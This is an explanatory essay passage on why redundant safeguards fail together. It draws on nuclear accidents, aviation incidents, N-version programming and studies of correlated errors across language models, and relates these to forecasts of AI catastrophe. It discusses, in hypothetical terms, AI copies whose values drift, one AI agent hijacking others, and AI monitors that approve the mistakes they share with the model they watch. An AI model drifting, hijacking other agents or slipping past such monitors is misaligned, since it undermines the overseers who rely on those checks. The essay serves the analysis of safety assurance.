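The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians. This gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, or it may arise because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Forecasters in Carlsmith's survey were also each asked whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating the total directly. This check is easy, but a large gap shows only that one of the two answers is wrong.

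In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used his own staged premises and put the risk at 77%. He thought this was probably too low, because he hadn't properly allowed for the fallacy and because catastrophe could come in ways his premises didn't cover. He used the method without getting a small number, so much of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's must come from disagreement about AI.

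More recently, a philosophy blogger reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, listed five things that could prevent disaster: humanity never builds superintelligent agents (10%), ordinary training makes them safe (70%), better alignment methods do (70%), a near miss leads people to shut them down (60%), or they prove unable to defeat humanity (20%). Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. This has the same form as the argument for redundant safeguards.

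The blogger knew about the fallacy and said that each figure was conditional on the earlier protections failing. Max Harms, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so is not enough. Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as people using an obedient AI to commit mass murder. The blogger had separately given misuse an 8% probability, about three times the 2.6% for misaligned AI, so by the blogger's own estimates the product leaves out most of the danger.

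Harms showed how easily the method can give the opposite result. To survive a century of superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive each of its hundred years. If a forecaster guesses that the chance of surviving any one year is 99%, the chance of extinction within the century is 63%. At 99.99% per year, it is 1%. Most of the estimated risk therefore comes from the forecaster's reluctance to go above 99%. The argument that small failures add up over time has the same structure, and is only as strong as its evidence for the risk at each step.

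Listing alternative routes to catastrophe can produce the opposite error, a total that is too high. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, gets a total of 40%. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total is 5%. People usually skip this calculation, say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and let the listener assume a large total. The list may also count the same danger twice under different names.

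How someone frames the question can decide which outcome looks improbable. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's report for listing the steps to catastrophe instead of asking what humanity must do to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The pension fund could frame the risk from its own AI system either way. An optimist lists five things that must go wrong before drift does harm, gives each a 50% chance, and concludes that the risk is 3%. A pessimist who gives the same chance to each of five things that must go right for the fund to stay safe concludes that the risk is 97%. The fund will either suffer harm or not, so the probabilities of harm and safety should add up to 100%, but multiplying gives only about 3% for each.

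Both people therefore have to answer the same questions. The optimist has to explain why the fifth protection would still work half the time if the other four had failed, and whether a drifted system could do harm without getting past all five. The pessimist has to explain whether safety needs all five conditions, and whether meeting the first four would make the fifth much more likely than 50%.

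## Do redundant engineered systems fail together?

In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US nuclear regulator, recounts that the AEC found the numbers impossibly optimistic and never published them. AEC staff blamed much of the error on the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

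Since then, reactors, aircraft and spacecraft have built up a long record of failures, and investigators have usually worked out what the failed parts had in common.

### A small fault tree

Engineers often calculate the failure probability of a redundant system with a fault tree. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it have to happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

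Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and needs only one. A pump stops if its motor fails or if it loses power, and both pumps draw their power from the same switchboard. Write A and B for the motor failures and S for a failure of the switchboard, each with a probability of 0.001. The plant loses cooling if

(A or S) and (B or S), which is the same as S or (A and B).

If two pumps share a switchboard, and the switchboard and each pump independently have a 0.001 probability of failing, the probability of losing both pumps is about 0.001 + 0.001², or 0.001001. An analyst who calculates the failure probability of each pump separately, including the switchboard, gets about 0.002. Multiplying the two results gives 0.000004, which is about 250 times too low because it treats each pump as if it had its own switchboard.

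The tree shows the shared switchboard only because the analyst included it. If the same technician services both motors and fits the wrong bearing in each, A and B also have a common cause, but it will be missing from the tree unless the analyst thought of the technician.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC started a much larger study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. The NRC, which by then had taken over regulating reactors, published it in 1975 as WASH-1400. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works.

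Rasmussen's team looked for dependence at every stage. They drew the trees in enough detail to show hardware that several systems shared, and they included valves that workers might forget to reopen after a test. In many systems, common causes between components barely changed the result, because a single failure could disable the whole system and was much more likely than any combination of failures. The estimates for those systems therefore didn't rely on multiplying small probabilities.

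Where several components did have to fail together, the team often had no data on how dependent they were. It therefore calculated two bounds. The lower one was the product of the individual probabilities, and the upper one was the smallest of them. In most such cases it then took the geometric mean of the bounds. For two components that each fail with probability p, this is

√(p² × p) = p^1.5.

Samanta and Mitra (1981) explain in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* that this method gives too low an estimate when components are very reliable, because its lower bound becomes absurdly low. They also cite Fleming and Raabe, who estimated the beta factor from operating experience for six types of component and found values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. The table compares the methods, using a beta factor of 0.1 in the last column.

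| Failure probability of each component | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, by geometric mean | Both fail, if beta is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 | 1.1 × 10^-3 |
| 0.001 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-5 | 10^-4 |
| 0.0001 | 10^-8 | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| 0.00001 | 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-8 | 10^-6 |

Using the geometric mean assumes that when one component fails, the other fails with probability √p, where p is each component's failure probability. If an engineer made both components a hundred times more reliable, the assumption would imply that the second had also become ten times less likely to fail when the first does, but better reliability doesn't guarantee that.

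### What the reviewers found

After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed fault trees and event trees as a method but judged the treatment of common causes inadequate. Rasmussen's team had looked for common causes only in the accident sequences it had already judged likely enough to matter. A fire or an earthquake could set off a sequence the team had dismissed because it seemed to need several unrelated failures.

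Lewis and colleagues also explained why the independence assumption is attractive. Suppose an accident requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The accident then has a probability of one in a million. In 10,000 trials, the chance of the accident is only about 1%, but about 300 single events and three pairs will have occurred. Engineers can count and study these events and fix their causes. (Lewis and colleagues wrote that the first two events would occur 10,000 times before the chance of an accident reached 1%. On their own figures, each would occur about a hundred times, and the two together about once.) A common cause can produce all three events at once, without these earlier warnings.

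WASH-1400 also left out a trained crew's ability to improvise, which would make the true risk lower. The reviewers couldn't tell whether this error was larger than the error in the other direction, so they didn't conclude that the study had put the risk too low. They were sure only that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

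The nuclear industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which compares the review with earlier ones by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that WASH-1400 was probably too pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, it was off by a factor of less than four. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel draws on, Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right", except where data had been lacking.

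WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. US light-water power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island in March 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 18%, so this one is weak evidence against the estimate and can't settle whether it was right.

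WASH-1400 identified one of the most important human errors as an operator testing the backup feedwater pumps one after another and leaving the valves closed on all of them. Samanta and Mitra point out that such errors are dependent because the same person follows the same procedure each time. At Three Mile Island, the backup pumps started but delivered no water at first, because workers had left the valves on both lines closed. Operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and the damage to the core came mainly from a relief valve that stuck open. Still, leaving the valves closed was a common cause of failure that analysts had identified four years earlier.

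### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal while using a candle to look for air leaks. The plant had several safety systems that could each supply cooling water, and regulations required their cables to run separately so that one fire couldn't disable them all. Lewis and colleagues found that the builders had violated those rules. The fire disabled various systems that the designers had counted as independent.

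After five and a half hours, the crew had lost control of all eleven of the relief valves that had kept the pressure low enough for ordinary pumps to add water. That left only a pump meant for driving the control rods to supply water, and it was too small to cool the reactor for long. The crew repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

WASH-1400 estimated that the plant had about a 1 in 300 chance of a meltdown once the fire had started. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and Rasmussen's team treated this as a random event with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner than they did. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped because the tank was empty. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to noticing that a car has gone 250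 miles on a full tank of fuel, and concluding that it has about one chance in seven of going 500 on the next.

The four valves could fail together because they shared an air tank, and whole systems could fail together because of the cables. The crew was the last line of defence and mostly succeeded. Browns Ferry therefore supports both of the reviewers' complaints about WASH-1400, that it gave too little weight to common causes of failure and too little credit to the crew.

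### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had thirteen emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, and the available generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Only one generator kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

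If each generator failed independently once in every hundred times it was needed, the chance of a particular twelve failing together would be 10^-24. But most of the generators stood in basements near the shore, so a flood high enough to reach one would reach the others.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident, three of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood higher up. The water did not destroy them, but two were useless because they fed their power through switchgear in flooded basements. The third had working switchgear and kept reactors 5 and 6 safe. This diversity would have saved more reactors if the designers had extended it to everything the generators needed.

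An AI developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that has a different design from the system it watches but depends on the same logs. If the logs are incomplete, the difference in design won't help.

### Counting shared failures

The NRC has collected data on common-cause failures for decades. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes how analysts search nuclear plants' reports of equipment failures for cases in which several components failed from one cause. The estimates use the most recent 15 years of data to reflect how plants perform now. The current estimates are in Ma and Kvarfordt's *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (2022).

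These analysts mostly use alpha factors. An alpha factor is the share of failure events in a group of components that involve a given number of them. It is easy to confuse with a beta factor, which is the share of component failures that occur in shared events. Suppose a plant records 100 failure events among pairs of pumps, and both pumps failed in four of them. The alpha factor for double failures is 4/100, or 0.04. Those events include 104 pump failures, eight of them in double failures, so the beta factor is 8/104, or about 0.08.

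Estimates of the shared fraction, beta, from the US data have often been a few per cent, lower than the range Fleming and Raabe found in the 1970s. Fleming and Raabe had suggested that beta might be stable across types of equipment. Later analysts found that it can differ greatly between pumps, valves, strainers and generators, and recommended estimating it separately for each type.

Even with a beta factor of only 3%, adding identical components can reduce the risk by a factor of about 33 at most.

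Samanta and Mitra point out that when people service a safeguard's components in order, the effect of a mistake depends on when it happens. A technician who makes a mistake on the first of three components may repeat it on the other two, but a mistake on the third affects only the third. A hardware fault in any of the three, by contrast, might damage the others. A single beta factor can't represent this difference. Samanta and Mitra also found that making each component more reliable, or changing the type of system, is often better than trying to reduce the dependence between failures.

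### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers aim for a probability of about 10^-9 per flight hour for each failure that would be catastrophic. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so dividing the total equally gives 10^-9 for each.

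This step holds even if the failures are dependent, because the total probability can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. But it assumes there are about 100 such conditions, and nobody derived that number from the design of a particular aircraft. If there were 1,000, the same target for each condition would allow ten times as many accidents.

Independence matters when a manufacturer has to show that its design meets the target. Suppose two channels must both fail within the same hour to cause a crash. If they are independent, each can fail about once in 30,000 hours and the pair still meets the target of 10^-9 per hour. If 1% of their failures are shared, the pair fails at about 3 × 10^-7 per hour, 300 times the target. Whether anyone can test for such a low rate is a separate question.

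*AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the aircraft can still land safely. Designers must also assume further failures on the same flight, including undetected ones, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. A manufacturer can therefore dismiss a combination of failures by multiplying their probabilities, but it can't defend a part whose failure would bring down the aircraft by calculating that the part almost never fails. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a later FAA rule, standardised the criteria for these analyses across an aircraft's systems, including its flight controls and engines.

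### Eastern 855

On 5 May 1983, a Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a warning light showed low oil pressure in the second of the three engines at 9:15. The crew shut that engine down and turned back. The same warning then came on for the other two engines, which stopped at 9:28 and 9:33.

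The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed at Miami on that engine at 9:46, and nobody was hurt.

Each engine had its own oil supply, so a leak in one could not drain another. But mechanics had just replaced a magnetic plug in each of the three engines' oil systems, and had left off the rubber O-ring seals on all three. The oil leaked out in flight. In its accident report, the NTSB blamed the mechanics for not following the procedure, their supervisors for not enforcing it, and the airline's managers for not taking similar incidents seriously enough.

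In a letter about the accident, the NTSB listed twelve earlier incidents, all within about twenty months, in which Eastern's engines of this type had lost oil. Eight of them each led to the shutdown of one engine, and in three of those eight the mechanics had left off all the seals.

So this common cause gave some warning before it disabled all the engines. Somebody who treated the earlier shutdowns as random failures would have calculated a tiny chance of three on one flight, but would have missed that the crew who left out the seals might well repeat the mistake on the next engine. Similarly, when an AI company finds one drifted copy, the drift rate matters less than whether the cause was in that copy's own history or in a training step that every copy went through.

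### United 232

The DC-10 that flew as United 232 on 19 July 1989 had three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid and pumps. The pilots needed at least one to move the control surfaces. Over Iowa, a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart because of a crack that had grown from a flaw in the metal. The NTSB found in its 1990 report that the failure disabled the hydraulic system attached to that engine, and that fragments cut the lines of the other two.

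The three systems were separate along most of the aircraft, but their lines came close together in the tail. This is hard to avoid, because backups that move the same rudder and elevators all have to reach the tail. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

One failure caused the others, and the three hydraulic systems had no common defect. Ellen feared the same kind of failure if one AI agent hijacked the rest. The manufacturer later added a valve to one system so that a break in the tail would not drain all its fluid. Another pump or a fourth set of lines along the same route would have helped much less.

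### Two engines over the ocean

The best evidence for redundancy in aviation comes from twin-engine airliners on long routes. US rules once required them to stay close enough to an airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The FAA extended this limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 in 1988, for aircraft and airlines that met strict conditions. To qualify for 180 minutes, an aircraft's engine type could have no more than about 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 hours.

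At that rate, the chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is 4 × 10^-5. The chance that the other stops during the three hours it may take to reach an airport is 6 × 10^-5. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the product of these, 2.4 × 10^-9 per flight hour. If each engine shut down a tenth as often, that chance would fall a hundredfold.

Airlines have flown such routes for about four decades without losing an aircraft to unrelated failures of both engines. This record matches the prediction from multiplying the engines' individual failure probabilities, which supports the method in this case.

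Twin-engine aircraft have lost power in both engines for connected reasons. In 2001 an Air Transat flight over the Atlantic developed a fuel leak at one engine after a faulty repair. The crew opened a valve that let the leaking side draw on the other side's fuel, and both engines ran out of fuel. In 2008 ice in the fuel system cut the power of both engines of a British Airways 777 just before it landed in London. In 2009 a flock of geese stopped both engines of a US Airways flight, which landed on the Hudson River.

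Multiplying the probabilities correctly predicted that engines would rarely fail together by coincidence, and the double failures that did occur had shared causes. Such failures have stayed rare partly because regulators and airlines work directly to prevent them. For example, US rules for long twin-engine flights restrict airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit, the kind of mistake that nearly brought down Eastern 855.

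### Two estimates for the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

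A range safety officer based the estimate of 1 in 100 on the record of earlier flights. Of about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or roughly 1 in 25. He lowered this to about 1 in 50 to allow for improvements since the early rockets, and then to perhaps 1 in 100 for the special care taken over the shuttle. No comparable record supported the figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman reported that NASA officials defended it partly by arguing that a crewed vehicle had to be much more reliable than an uncrewed one, which is a reason to want a low probability but not evidence that NASA had achieved it.

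The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is about 1 in 68.

The O-ring that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between the segments of the booster rockets, and the second was supposed to hold any hot gas that got past the first. But both were made of the same rubber, which stiffened in the cold on launch morning, and the pressure at ignition bent the joint in a way that opened the gap at both rings. NASA had recognised in 1982 that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent, and had stopped classifying the joint as redundant, but it kept flying the shuttle under a waiver.

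### The floor in quantum error correction

*AGI and Lock-in* relies most on independent failures when it discusses error correction, and quantum computers provide an unusually precise test of that independence. Their basic units, qubits, make errors often, so engineers spread one piece of information over many of them. The simplest method, a repetition code, in effect takes a majority vote. A code of distance 29 can correct up to 14 flipped qubits at once. If the flips are independent, each increase in distance should divide the error rate by a roughly constant factor.

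Researchers at Google tested this in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). The error rate at first fell exponentially with code size, as the theory predicts, but it stopped falling at about 10^-10 per cycle. The remaining errors came from bursts that hit many qubits together about once an hour, or once in 3 billion cycles. The researchers did not know what caused the bursts.

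Adding qubits could not push the error rate of an earlier generation of chips below about 10^-6, because high-energy particles such as cosmic rays disturbed many qubits at once. Google redesigned the circuits so that these impacts did less harm, which lowered the floor by a factor of about 10,000.

The qubits in a code have to be on the same chip to interact, so they are exposed to the same bursts. This is less of a problem for ordinary computers, because an institution can keep copies of a file on different continents. Finnveden's calculation for a billion-year file is therefore safer than the quantum result might suggest, though it still depends on worldwide common causes of failure being extremely rare.

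### Downer, Sagan and the engineers

The sociologist John Downer, in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), argues that engineers use redundancy both to make systems safer and to claim levels of reliability that they could never observe. Nobody can watch a new aircraft for a billion hours, but engineers can test parts for thousands of hours and multiply their failure probabilities. Downer accepts that redundancy is good at making systems safer, but doubts that it can support these reliability claims, because they depend on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

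He also points out that redundant parts need something to manage them, such as a computer that identifies which of three sensors is wrong or a switch that brings in the backup. If three channels have a joint failure probability of 10^-9 but the switch between them fails with probability 10^-5, the switch accounts for nearly all the risk. Adding a second switch would require something to choose between the two switches.

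In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous in three ways. An added part can interact with the rest and cause an accident that couldn't have happened before. People may check less carefully when they know that others are checking. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. His main example is guards at nuclear sites, where each extra guard makes an outside attack harder but could also be an insider who helps the attackers.

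The second of these makes multiplying the failure probabilities unreliable even when the safeguards have no physical connection. If the pension fund's auditors spend less time on trades that the AI monitor has approved, the audit is weakest on the bad trades that the monitor missed.

Engineers can reply that they already know redundant systems can fail together. The FAA treats redundancy as one of several principles, along with physical separation, high-quality parts and regular inspection. Lewis and colleagues thought defending against the events that start common-cause failures mattered more than arguing about how to calculate them. For nuclear plants, they could name eight kinds of these events, including fires, earthquakes, floods and human error. A plant that can withstand each of them doesn't need a perfect theory of how failures depend on one another. They added that redundancy and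 diversity still help to some extent against common causes, as the surviving generator at Fukushima later showed.

This is a good reply when the list is nearly complete. Nobody has a list for value drift comparable to the one nuclear engineers could draw from decades of industrial accidents. Even with that list, Fukushima flooded because its owner had underestimated an event on it.

Another reply is that airliners are extremely safe. Downer agrees, but in *Rational Accidents* (2024) he argues that the calculations did not establish this safety in advance. He attributes it to manufacturers flying similar designs for many millions of hours, investigating the crashes thoroughly, and changing the designs slowly enough for the lessons to carry over. If Downer is right, AI developers can't get the same assurance by copying the calculations, because they replace their models every few months and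 have seen few cases of drift to learn from.

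## Do separately built programs and AI models make different mistakes?

A spare computer protects an aircraft against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same faulty program, they will go wrong on the same inputs. Since the late 1970s, some engineers have therefore used separately written programs, a method called N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee studied. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed. The method was expensive because N programs cost about N times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are now trying it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

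### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately built programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

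Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255. Multiplying the failure rates also predicts less than one input on which three or more programs fail, but there were 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

One program written in Virginia failed on 323 of a million inputs. A program written in California failed on all 323 of those inputs, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. If the two programs had failed independently at those rates, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

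Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles works as well as comparing the angles themselves, but it doesn't when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other programmers.

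But programs can share a fault and still rarely fail on the same input. The mistake about cosines made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, yet it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make them fail on the same input, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everybody.

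### The dispute, and what voting still gained

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's best-known advocate, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so this account of the dispute comes from one side.

The critics said that the students had worked casually, that 200 tests were far too few, and that the task was too small to allow different designs. They cited their own UCLA study, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, and that the results were at least as reliable as those of the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because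 a vote goes wrong when most of the programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. The UCLA study had not reported how often that happened. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The best answer to the critics is that other researchers got the same result. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs with a method close to the one used at UCLA. The researchers ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-authored the study.

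Redundancy reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on 0.00004, about 18 times less often. In the NASA project, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. But if Knight and Leveson's programs had been independent, a majority of three would have failed on only about 0.000001 of inputs. Their majority vote would have met a requirement of one failure in 10,000, but an engineer who multiplied the probabilities and promised one in a million would have been wrong by a factor of more than thirty.

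Knight and Leveson stressed that their result applied to one small program and might not extend to others. They objected to using the method to claim extremely high reliability, and said they knew only of counterexamples to such claims.

### When two language models are both wrong

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same answer on questions both got wrong.

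| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

This matters for voting because wrong votes do less harm when they differ from one another. If two of three models are wrong but choose different answers, all three disagree and the operator knows to look more closely. If both choose the same wrong answer, it wins the vote.

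The measure only covers questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail together. Some of the agreement must also come from the questions themselves. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, good models that agree on the right answer will be marked wrong.

When both models were wrong, those from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and the fitted estimate rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One possible reason is that better models make fewer mistakes of their own but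 still get the questions wrong that mislead models in general. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different on the surface. Either way, an operator who buys the two best models from rival companies gets less diversity than the different brands would lead them to expect.

Shared mistakes also make one model less reliable at checking another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grading model, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the same company or family. If the pension fund uses one model to monitor another, the monitor will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

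### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models scored between 58% and 91%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

All fifteen models got the same 5 of the 305 questions wrong, or 1.6%. Multiplying their error rates gives a probability of about 3 × 10^-10 that every model gets a given question wrong. The observed rate is almost 50 million times as high.

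Those five questions were unusual. One depended on a document the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the right answer. So the models may not all have held the same mistaken belief about the law. But a bad question can still cause several models to make a mistake together, and AI systems at work will be asked bad questions too.

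The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. That is a little harsh, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Still, if the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time instead of 16%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

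They also found that the strongest models resembled one another regardless of which company made them. This is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues' result because it also counts agreement on right answers, and two models that are usually right will often agree.

### Asking one model thirty times, or thirty models once

The pension fund's forty copies are all instances of one model, so asking them the same question is more like asking one model forty times than asking forty different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the difference by collecting 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They measured each error in orders of magnitude.

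They split the error of a model's k-th answer to question j into three parts:

error = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the further error that all its answers to question j share, and u_jk is what varies from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of c_j across questions and B is the average variance of u_jk within a question, the mean squared error after averaging N answers is

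μ² + A + B/N.

Averaging more answers reduces only the last term. For a typical model, the shared part A made up about 91% of the variance, so averaging could remove little of it. Teams of thirty copies had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. With correlation r, N answers are worth

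N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65. Different models help more, but thirty of them are still worth fewer than two independent ones.

For a given question, the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. The copies behaved like independent samples from the same mistaken view, so an operator who checked only whether they influenced one another would have found nothing wrong.

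Letting the copies see one another's answers and revise their own made their shared error harder to notice. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had barely changed. Agreement after discussion was therefore poor evidence that the answer was right.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of the models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may differ for the strongest systems.

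### One hidden factor

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, offer a simple mathematical model of such errors for true-or-false questions. For each question, AI model j gets a score

Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j,

and it answers wrongly if the score is below a threshold τ. U is the same for all the models, and a low value means that the question is hard for everyone. ξ_j is a separate random number for each model. All these numbers come from the standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that such a number is below x, an error rate of ε requires Φ(τ) = ε. The value of ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the models share.

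Adding more models can't reduce the error of a vote to zero. Once U is fixed, each model errs independently with probability

Φ((τ − √ρ × U) / √(1 − ρ)).

With a very large number of models, the majority is wrong whenever this probability is above 1/2, which happens when U is less than τ/√ρ. The chance of that is

Φ(τ/√ρ),

so this is the lowest error rate that voting can reach.

| Error rate of each model | Lowest possible, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.55 | ρ = 0.9 |
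|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 13% | 19% |
| 1% | about 10^-11 % | 0.09% | 0.7% |

Turkmen and colleagues fitted this kind of model to 12 language models' answers to 8,366 true-or-false medical questions, and it closely reproduced how often several language models were wrong at once. The average value of ρ was 0.55 on these questions and 0.9 for judging whether film reviews were positive. On the medical questions, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for language models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for those from different families. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between families on their questions.

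Choosing five models with this in mind gave an error rate of 16.3% at best, slightly lower than the 17.0% from taking the five most accurate.

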